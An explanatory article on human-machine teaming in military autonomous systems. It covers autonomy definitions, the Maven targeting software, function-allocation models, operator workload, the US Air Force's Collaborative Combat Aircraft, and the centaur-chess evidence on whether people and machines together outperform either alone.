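# Human-machine teaming in military autonomous systems and the limits of machine self-knowledge

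## What is a human-machine team in the armed forces?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines that share a task, each acting partly on its own and depending on the others. Armed forces use such teams to search satellite images for targets, plan strikes, send uncrewed aircraft ahead of crewed ones and shoot down incoming missiles. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, lists four elements of a team: people, machines, their interactions, and the interfaces through which they interact. It notes that most of the interactions involve algorithms with no physical form rather than robots.

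### Teams and tools

An expert committee explains in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* that a soldier does not form a team with a gun, a helmet or a map, however heavily the soldier relies on them. This equipment does not share an understanding of the task and has no role that interlocks with the soldier's. For the same reason, the committee does not count people as a team if they each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders.

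Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a policy guide from a British and an American research institute, use feedback to distinguish a human-machine team from a person using a tool. A gunner knows what an artillery piece does and can predict the result, barring accidents. The gun produces no information that the gunner must then take into account. A drone that classifies targets by itself does produce such information. The operator's rules limit what the drone does, and the drone's classifications change what the operator does next. The operator therefore has to judge whether the drone's output is right, which the gunner never had to do.

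Many real systems are near the line between tool and teammate. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* counts among existing teams a US Navy landing aid called MAGIC CARPET, in which the pilot holds the flight path while a computer makes the hundreds of small corrections that a carrier landing needs. The same essay also gives a stricter test, under which a tool takes inputs and performs only assigned functions while a teammate pursues goals. By that test, MAGIC CARPET looks more like a tool.

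The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and the National Academies committee both want the person in charge, but they disagree about the word "teammate". Shneiderman rejects it because it invites users to expect too much, and prefers terms such as "supertool". The committee answers that militaries have long worked with animals, and that members of a team need not have equal authority or responsibility.

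### Autonomy and the loop

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses and carries out actions without further instruction, within limits people have set. It can be autonomous for some actions and not others, although people often speak of autonomy as something a whole machine has or lacks. The National Academies committee asks two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A soldier who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action. A spacecraft that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that function, and perhaps none for any other. A drone can steer itself and recognise vehicles while a person chooses which vehicle to hit.

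The most important function in a weapon is target selection. American definitions come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update in 2026. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and home in without help. A specific group means a particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than every tank of a certain model.

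Many analysts describe the same distinctions by saying that a person is in, on or out of the decision loop, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the two sets of terms.

With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. The Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

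With a human *on* the loop, a person watches the machine and can stop it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode, for example, picks out incoming missiles and fires at them while an operator supervises. The operator doesn't approve each shot because a large salvo can arrive too fast for that. The Pentagon requires most autonomous weapons to pass a senior review, but it exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against such attacks.

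A human *out of* the loop can do neither. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence reported in use in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no radio link to an operator. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy drone, from the early 1990s, searched for and destroyed enemy radars. Kaushal and colleagues don't count full autonomy of this kind as teaming, because the human and the machine no longer depend on each other.

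These positions depend on choices as well as engineering. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator *on* the loop, but its chief executive describes the operator as *in* it, and the difference is a matter of settings and procedure. One weapon can also occupy different positions for different functions. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators were in the loop when they chose the final targets on their screens, but out of it for the last stretch of flight, when the drones could adjust their own paths after losing the radio signal.

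### Software that recommends, machines that move

Military human-machine teams use two broad types of machine. The first is the decision-support system, software that gathers data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. The leading example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the main industrial partner.

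*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives a detailed public account of the software. Maven combines drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user checks the label and selects a target. The software then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds.

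Since late 2024 Maven has also included a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Users can ask it about the battlefield in ordinary language and have it propose courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what, in what order, to reach an objective. The model was Anthropic's Claude until 2026, when a contract dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons led the government to order its replacement. Maven is planning software, not a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within an autonomous weapon.

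People act on what Maven recommends. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises, and describes a workflow in which the chain of command must approve each request to strike. It also gives the best-known measure of Maven's effect: with about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS adds that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the public figures it cites cover speed and staffing, not the share of targets that were correct.

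The second family consists of machines that move or shoot. Robot wingmen are relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that fly with a crewed jet and take their tasks from its pilot. Nurkin and Siegel counted at least seven countries with such programmes in 2023. A person controls a drone with autonomous terminal guidance until the last phase of its flight, when it follows the selected target by itself. This helps when the enemy jams the radio link. Air-defence batteries also belong to this family.

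Errors take effect differently in each family. A wrong label in Maven stays on a screen until somebody acts on it, whereas a wrong match in a homing drone leads to an impact within seconds. Systems from different families can also be used together. A weapon may count as semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, even though that person chose from a list that software drew up.

### Why armed forces want teams, and how many they have

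Speed is the advantage officials mention most. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and about 3 percent analysing it. Teaming also offers mass, because one pilot can direct several aircraft and a smaller staff can control more forces. Machines can also go where commanders would rather not send people, such as up to an unexploded bomb or into heavily defended airspace. Kaushal and colleagues warn that the saving in people may be smaller than it looks. Machines need crews to repair and supply them, and an enemy has strong reason to target the few operators who remain.

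Armed forces could in principle pursue all of these goals by removing the person. They keep human judgment partly because they think it is better at some things. In early 2024, Kaushal and colleagues judged people better at tasks that depend on context, and machines better at volume, precision, speed and repetition. That comparison shifts as AI improves. The other reason is that people carry the legal and moral responsibility for what the team does, as the National Academies committee points out, and this does not change as AI improves.

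About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. The number passed 100,000 after the United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, according to a senior Pentagon official's conference remarks, reported in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Allies are buying it too. Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on November 27, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026). The Pentagon has requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management program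 for 2027.

The clearest sign of the American military's intent for machines that move and shoot is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. It is a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the schedule, which calls for a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027 and a first working capability by October 1, 2027. A new command of this rank also needs authorisation from Congress.

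### Machine self-knowledge and the noticing of errors

Machine self-knowledge is a machine's ability to estimate accurately how likely its own output is to be right. The term implies nothing about consciousness. An outsider can measure this ability by comparing the confidence the machine attaches to its outputs with how often those outputs are right. If a detector labels a hundred objects as vehicles at 90 percent confidence and ninety of them are vehicles, its confidence matches its accuracy, which engineers call calibration.

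A system's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average and still leave an operator badly informed. Brookings gives the example of a vision system that is right in 90 percent of all tests but fails every time in poor visibility. If the system reported 90 percent confidence for every image, that figure would be correct overall but useless in fog. To help a team, the system's confidence has to vary from case to case and drop when visibility is poor.

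A second team member improves accuracy only if someone notices errors and can distinguish them from correct results. In a hypothetical example, a machine labels 100 objects and gets 10 wrong. If a person accepts every label, all 10 errors remain, however expert that person is. If the person corrects six errors but also changes three correct labels, the total falls to seven. If they change eight correct labels instead, the total rises to 12, which is worse than the machine alone. A team can gain speed without this selective checking, but it will also produce errors faster.

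Either the human or the machine can notice a problem. The Pentagon directive requires a weapon to break off an engagement or ask the operator for further input if it cannot complete the engagement within its time, area and other limits. The rule covers only problems the weapon can detect. If a weapon mistakes a truck for a missile launcher while within its time and area limits, the rule does not stop it. On the human side, Probasco reports that soldiers using Maven noticed one of its algorithms performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

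Sometimes neither the operators nor the machine detects an error. In another Brookings example, a vision system confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike, but that building also happens to contain enemy fighters. Because the strike looks like a success, the operators may never learn that the system failed, and nothing prevents the same failure next time.

Pressure for speed can reduce the time people have to review each decision. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds for the whole cell, or 72 seconds per decision if 20 people worked in parallel on separate decisions. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that analysts fear shrinking review time will turn human approval into a formality. This worry grew after a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, although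 it is unclear whether AI played any part in that strike.

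## How is work divided between people and machines?

Designers of a human-machine team must decide which jobs the machine does, which the person does, and how each keeps track of the other. Engineers call this function allocation. The earliest method, from 1951, compared the abilities of people and machines. Later methods split a task into stages and automated each stage separately. More recent work focuses on how people and machines coordinate.

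The US Air Force has to decide how to divide work between pilots and machines in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is developing robot wingmen for crewed fighters. A pilot can't fly a second aircraft by hand while flying the first, so the wingman has to do most of its own flying. But the pilot still needs to know enough about what it is doing to notice and correct its mistakes.

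### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the design of future air traffic control systems. One chapter contained 11 statements about what people and machines of the time did better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the statements, which come to roughly this:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
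|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
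| Judgment | |

Read literally, the list gives each job to whichever side does it better. A wingman's computer would hold formation, which is repetitive and needs fast reactions, and the pilot would judge whether a distant aircraft was hostile.

Fitts's group warned that nobody could predict future machines, and machines have since caught up with or overtaken people in several abilities that its list credited to people. They now store and retrieve far more than any person can, and they compete with people at recognising patterns. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024) offers a modern version of the list. Like the comparison by Kaushal and colleagues, it assigns context to people, and volume and speed to machines. For example, software may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image without understanding why their commander put them there. Ryseff adds that algorithms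 will never understand which adversaries a country ought to defeat. Fitts's group avoided such predictions, and the progress of machines since then suggests that it was right to do so.

Critics' more basic objection, beyond the list's age, was that it treats people and machines as rivals for each job, when a designer wants partners who make up for each other's weaknesses. Ryseff gives the example of a bomb detector. The easiest detector to train is one that recognises badly hidden bombs, which soldiers would mostly see anyway. Suppose that soldiers find 60 bombs out of 100. Tested alone, a detector that finds 55 of the same 60 looks almost three times as good as one that finds only 20, but it adds nothing to the team's total. If those 20 are all among the 40 that the soldiers miss, the second detector raises the total to 80.

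Tasks are also hard to separate. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that automating one part of a job changes the rest of it, so a machine can't simply take a person's place. If a wingman plans its own route, the pilot no longer has to plan that route but does have to check where the wingman is going, a new task that the original division of work didn't include. The best division can also change within minutes. A pilot can choose the wingman's route on a quiet patrol but not while dodging a missile.

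De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it explains which jobs engineers have automated, namely those that machines do better, and that it does so more simply and generally than the detailed models that followed. They note that many of those models apply to only one kind of system or have been tested only in the laboratory. The defence is reasonable but limited, because a theory that explains past decisions doesn't help a designer decide how the pilot should monitor the wingman. Researchers still return to the list. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on function allocation in a physical task that a person and a robot carried out together.

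### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different level instead of automating the whole task or none of it. They also accepted that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

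In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of how work can be divided between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shorter list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

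Consider a hypothetical search for a missile launcher hidden at the edge of a wood:

| Function | What the machine does | What the person does | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Points drone cameras at places where radar has picked up movement | Sets the area to search | High |
| Analyse | Labels objects in the images and ranks them by confidence | Checks the images of the top-ranked objects | High |
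| Decide | Lists three ways to strike the launcher | Picks one, or none | Low |
| Act | Guides the missile to the selected point | Can call off the strike until shortly before impact | High |

The designer can change one row without changing the others. If the designer sets the software to strike after 20 seconds unless someone objects, the decision moves from level 3 to level 6 and the person moves from in the loop to on the loop, but the cameras, labels and missile stay the same.

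Parasuraman and colleagues would choose levels of automation by first asking how each option affects the person. It might overload the person, for example, or leave the person unaware of what is happening, too trusting or out of practice. Then they would consider how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action could do. They are more willing to automate gathering and analyzing information than making risky decisions.

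This advice has a weakness when the errors come early. Suppose the cameras in the example photograph 12 suspicious objects, and the software discards 9, including the real launcher, because its confidence is low. The person who decides can reject the remaining three, and so prevent a strike on a farm truck, but can't select the launcher because it never appears on the screen.

Military planners also misused the scale by treating it as a development plan, in which each new vehicle should reach a higher level than the last. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on autonomy. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the task force unanimously recommended dropping the debate over levels, because a mission contains many functions, often running at the same time, and each can have its own split between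 person and machine. This is a good argument against giving a whole drone a single level, but a weaker one against the four-function model, which already gives each function its own level.

Bradshaw and colleagues make a further criticism that does apply to the model, which is that levels describe who does what but not how the partners coordinate. They propose replacing the single scale with two questions: how much the machine can do without help (self-sufficiency) and how much people allow it to do (self-directedness).

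Problems arise when a machine's freedom to act doesn't match its abilities. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than their controllers let them. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. But a capable machine with suitable freedom can still be a bad partner if it doesn't show people what it is doing or what it will do next. Woods calls this "strong silent automation". An example would be a wingman that flew perfectly but turned across the pilot's path without warning.

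### Designing for interdependence

This group proposed coactive design as the remedy, and *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets it out as a method for engineers. The method starts from how the partners depend on each other. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that one partner can't do the job without the other. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are "soft", meaning that one partner could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning or a remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

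Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person depends on a guide dog to find a safe path, and the dog then needs to know where the person wants to go. Similarly, a pilot who sends a drone ahead to look for enemy aircraft gains the use of its sensors but must tell it where to look and interpret what it finds.

The method's main tool is a table. The designer breaks the job into small tasks and lists the knowledge, skills and other resources that each one needs. The designer then rates how well each partner could perform the task, and how much each could help if the other performed it. For example, if a drone identifies distant aircraft well but not always correctly, and the pilot could sometimes correct it, the designer marks an opportunity to improve reliability. The pilot then needs to see what the drone's sensors recorded and have some way to change the label. The designer also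 fills in the table with the pilot identifying the aircraft and the drone helping, because one arrangement may work when the other fails.

Fitts's list would have ended with a name next to the task. The coactive table ends with requirements for the software and the display, and Johnson and colleagues group these under three headings. A partner is *observable* if others can see its relevant status and what it knows about the task. It is *predictable* if others can rely on what it will do when they plan their own actions. It is *directable* if others can influence what it does. All three apply in both directions, so the machine also has to take account of the person. For a drone flying with a fighter, they might mean the following:

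| Requirement | The drone's software has to | The pilot's display has to |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Report its position, fuel, weapons, current task and sensor contacts, with the time of each report | Show these on one map and mark any information that is out of date |
| Predictable | Plan ahead, send its plan, and follow agreed rules if the radio link fails | Draw the route the drone intends to fly and show when it will next change task |
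| Directable | Accept a new order in the middle of a task, confirm it, and report if it can't comply | Let the pilot redirect the drone or stop an attack with one or two actions |

The first two rows help a pilot notice an error, and the third lets the pilot act on it. If any row is missing, the other two are much less useful. For example, a pilot who sees that the drone has picked the wrong target but has to go through five menus to stop it is little better off than one who never noticed.

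Johnson and colleagues say that designers should provide just enough of each quality to support the relationships they have chosen, because too much information can be as bad as too little. Their evidence comes from a 2013 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which 26 teams from eight countries controlled a simulated robot through three disaster-response tasks. Johnson's team won, which is encouraging, but a contest can't separate the effect of a design method from the effect of good programmers and well-practised operators.

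### How much should a machine reveal?

Designers who want a machine to be observable must still decide how much detail it should show. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of transparency for agents, meaning software that plans or acts for its user. At the first level, the agent shows what it is doing and what it is trying to achieve. At the second, it also shows its reasons, including the constraints it has considered. At the third, it adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

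If a wingman changed course, a first-level display would show that it was turning north towards its search area. A second-level display would add that it was avoiding a radar site on the direct route. A third-level display would add a prediction that it would arrive six minutes late, with a 30 percent chance of losing its radio link on the way. At this third level the machine reports on its own competence, which is useful only if its estimates are right.

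An experiment published in 2016 by Joseph Mercado, Chen and others supports the scheme. Participants commanded several uncrewed vehicles with help from an agent that recommended a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. The agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Participants did better at higher levels of the display, with no increase in response time or workload.

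Ryseff reads the research on explanations less favourably. He writes that experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. People tend to believe a partner who shows no sign of deception, and a machine never shows any. Knowing how the machine reached its answer is also little help to people who don't know how to reach the right one.

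The two findings may be compatible. Participants in the 2016 experiment had information to check the agent's reasoning against, so an explanation could reveal what the agent had left out. A pilot who has only the wingman's sensor data has nothing to check the wingman's reasoning against. If so, designers should spend as much effort on giving the pilot an independent source of information as on making the wingman explain itself. Ryseff proposes letting people train with prototypes long enough to learn from experience where the machines tend to fail.

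### How many machines can one person direct?

All of these methods assume that the person has time to look at the machine. When one person directs several machines, that time becomes scarce. The usual arrangement is supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, watches whether things are going to plan and steps in when they aren't. In the early 2000s, researchers at Brigham Young University, among them Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, developed a simple estimate of how many machines one supervisor can handle:

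machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions and get it working well again. If a drone can fly unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time, one operator can manage five drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can serve the other four for 30 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs attention.

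Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later included the time that machines spend waiting in the interaction time. A drone may wait while the operator serves another one or works out what the waiting drone has been doing, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. If waiting adds 30 seconds to each visit, the total rises to 60 seconds and the operator can handle only three drones.

| Situation | Neglect time | Time per visit, with waiting | Drones |
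|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting | 120 s | 30 s | 5 |
| Operator also spends 10 s checking the drone's work | 120 s | 40 s | 4 |
| 30 s of waiting | 120 s | 60 s | 3 |
| 30 s of waiting, but the drone can fly alone twice as long | 240 s | 60 s | 5 |

The second row matters most for catching errors. Spending ten seconds on checking at each visit means the operator can handle one fewer drone, so a commander who wants as many machines per person as possible has a reason to cut the checking. The last row shows why engineers put so much effort into autonomy, since longer neglect times can make up for slow interaction. But measuring neglect time depends on correctly judging whether the machine is working acceptably. A drone that follows the wrong vehicle with high confidence for ten minutes appears to have a long neglect time.

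The formula is also optimistic because it assumes that the drones need help one at a time, at regular intervals, and that the operator never gets tired, loses attention or has other tasks. In combat, several drones are likely to need help at once, for instance when the enemy starts jamming. Five drones is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a safe number.

One person can supervise more robots by directing them as a swarm instead of controlling each one. In field tests for DARPA's OFFSET programme at Fort Campbell in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 air and ground robots, some of them simulated. The operator chose a tactic, such as watching a building, and software assigned the robots and planned their routes. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the operator's workload from body-worn sensors. The workload was often too high by their measure, but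 only for a few minutes at a time, and the operator still completed the missions.

For the purposes of the formula, this operator was directing a handful of groups. A hundred robots make five groups of 20, and each group needs about as much attention as one drone did before. However, the operator sees much less of each robot. Workload is also a poor measure of how well an operator catches errors, because an operator can be comfortable with the workload while one robot in 20 searches the wrong building.

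### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft in late 2026

The first pilots to direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) will manage far fewer drones, but they will also be flying a fighter. The programme's first stage, Increment 1, consists of two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, controlled a YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the flight as a demonstration of tactical control. The pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave the drone high-level directives, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Air Force pilots will first direct the drones from F-22s (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*).

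A high-level directive sets a goal, such as searching a particular place, and the drone's software works out the heading, speed and height. In terms of the four functions, the drone gathers information with its own sensors and carries out most actions itself. Software on either aircraft can do much of the analysis, but a person still decides whether to attack. At a conference on December 1, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, spoke of presenting the combined data to the individual "responsible for making lethal decisions".

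The Air Force buys the drone separately from the software that makes its tactical choices. In June it selected six companies for this "mission autonomy" software (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). Separate purchasing should make it easier to replace the software without replacing the aircraft. But after a software change, a drone that looks the same from the cockpit could behave differently, and experience with the old version might mislead the pilot about what it will do.

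The hardware is advancing quickly. The June awards included production contracts for the Increment 1 aircraft (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). By September, the Air Force had recently raised its planned fleet to at least 500 of the drones by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). At the start of December, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay. The launch provides evidence about the aircraft and the missile, but little about whether a busy pilot could tell that the drone had chosen the wrong target.

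Up to six designs could go forward to the next stage, Increment 2, and concept work could finish by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

The human side is less advanced. Cropsey said that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general, and that the Air Force still had to make a very complex battle simple for the person in the cockpit. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, counts this among the problems the service must solve before using the drones operationally. The formula suggests that if a pilot can spare only half their attention for the wingmen, an interaction that should take 30 seconds takes 60, and the number of drones the pilot can manage falls from five to three, even with no other waiting.

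Cropsey's model for a solution is the phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. A similarly simple interface would reduce interaction time, but it could conflict with observability by hiding details a pilot may need, such as the fact that a target label came from a single blurred image. Designers have to use tests with crewed aircraft to find the few facts that would change the pilot's decision, then show those. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a June 2026 test of human-machine teaming at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where a group that included the Air Force used a tablet in a demonstration of remote command from an F-35 to an MQ-20 drone. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) presents a larger test, the exercise Emerald Flag, as a new opportunity to see how the drones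 work with crewed forces.

### Is "teammate" a useful model?

Coactive design treats the machine as a teammate, a word Shneiderman rejects because it leads people to expect too much. Ryseff's account of trust suggests how the word could do harm. If people already give a machine the benefit of the doubt they give each other, calling it a teammate may encourage them to give it more.

In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) doubt that a machine can do a teammate's job. Members of a good team understand a situation in the same way, so they can react together when the plan fails. Humr and colleagues argue that machines can't share this understanding with people because they have too narrow a range of responses for a complex environment, can't reason about what would have happened if things had been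 different, and have nothing like pain or pleasure to signal that something is going badly wrong.

This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and part of it is out of date because current language models routinely handle "what if" questions, although the software that flies a drone may not. The argument also sets a very high standard, since a guide dog and its owner can cross a street safely even though the dog doesn't understand the street as its owner does.

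The National Academies committee takes roughly this view. It admits that current AI systems fall well short of what an effective teammate needs, but it values the teammate model because designers can use it to see what is missing. It also holds that a machine teammate need not work as a person would. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with both dogs and drones, and neither had to search the way a person does. The committee judges that a human-machine team will outperform its members working alone only if people can understand and predict the machine, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

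Shneiderman could accept all those conditions for a "supertool". The practical difference between a tool and a teammate lies in the soft dependencies, where a machine helps without being asked. Suppose a pilot orders an attack and the wingman's sensors suggest that the target is a friendly aircraft. A designer who thinks of the wingman as a tool may concentrate on carrying out the order quickly and reliably, while one who thinks of it as a teammate is more likely to ask what information it has that the pilot lacks, and to build in a warning. The teammate model gives designers a reason to look for places where a warning is needed, although tools can have alarms too. It is less useful for deciding how many warnings a pilot can take in while flying a fighter.

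## Do people and machines together beat either alone?

A human-machine team achieves *augmentation* when it does better than the person alone, and *synergy* when it does better than either the person or the machine alone. Suppose an analyst labels 80 percent of vehicles correctly, a machine labels 90 percent, and the two together label 86 percent. The team has achieved augmentation but not synergy, because the machine alone would have made fewer errors.

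Augmentation is easy if the machine is good. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person advised by a more accurate machine can improve just by following all of its advice. They then ask why, legal and ethical reasons aside, the person should be involved at all. Armed forces do have such reasons, but the idea that people and machines cover each other's errors is a claim about synergy. The most famous support for that claim comes from chess.

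### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the idea that followed, of people and machines playing "as partners". In 1998 Kasparov and another grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, tied 3–3 in a match in León, Spain, where each could consult a computer. Pairs of a person and a computer became known as centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth.

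Centaurs became famous through a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers. Grandmasters with computers took part, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won by running three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines. He concluded that weak players with computers and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players with computers and a worse process. The idea reached the Pentagon, where Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work spoke of "centaur warfighting" in 2016.

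One tournament is weak evidence, and in a larger comparison the centaurs' advantage in their best years was less clear than the 2005 result suggested. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a newer chess program to judge 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 highest rates of choosing the program's preferred move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Thinking time may explain part of that difference, since the best computer results came from matches with longer time limits.

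Chess engines then kept improving. In 2017 an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third.

Correspondence chess games can last for years and the rules allow engines, so top-level games are played between human-engine teams. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, explains how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. That endgame was a draw, since the defender could set up a blockade that the extra pawn couldn't break. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different endgame, which he won. The win was too many moves ahead for the engines to find, but a person could work it out with enough effort.

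Engines built on neural networks closed most of these gaps within about two years. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The next final ended in August 2025 after almost three years, and ten people shared the title. It produced 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 because one of the players had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). A year later, the players in the following final had finished 54 percent of their games, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

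These draws show that no finalist now adds enough to an engine to beat another finalist's engine. They don't prove that the people contribute nothing, because two very strong sides may draw at chess anyway, and the championship doesn't enter an unaided engine for comparison.

### Why disagreements decide the result

A little arithmetic shows why a partner who was once valuable can become almost useless. Suppose that a person and a machine answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an object in an image is a missile launcher. The machine is right 90 percent of the time and the person 80 percent. Their errors are independent, which means that the person is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the machine gets wrong. Out of 100 cases, on average:

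| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 72 | 18 |
| Machine wrong | 8 | 2 |

The two agree on 74 cases, and checking one answer against the other gives no reason to change either. They disagree on 26, and the team's success depends on how it settles those:

team accuracy = 72 + 26 × (share of disagreements settled correctly)

If the team always sides with the machine, it settles 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly and scores 90 percent, the same as the machine alone. To do better, it must settle more than 18 (69 percent) of them correctly. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would give an expected score of 85 percent, and settling them all correctly would give 98 percent. The team in the earlier example, which scored 86 percent, settled only 14 correctly, one more than expected from coin tosses.

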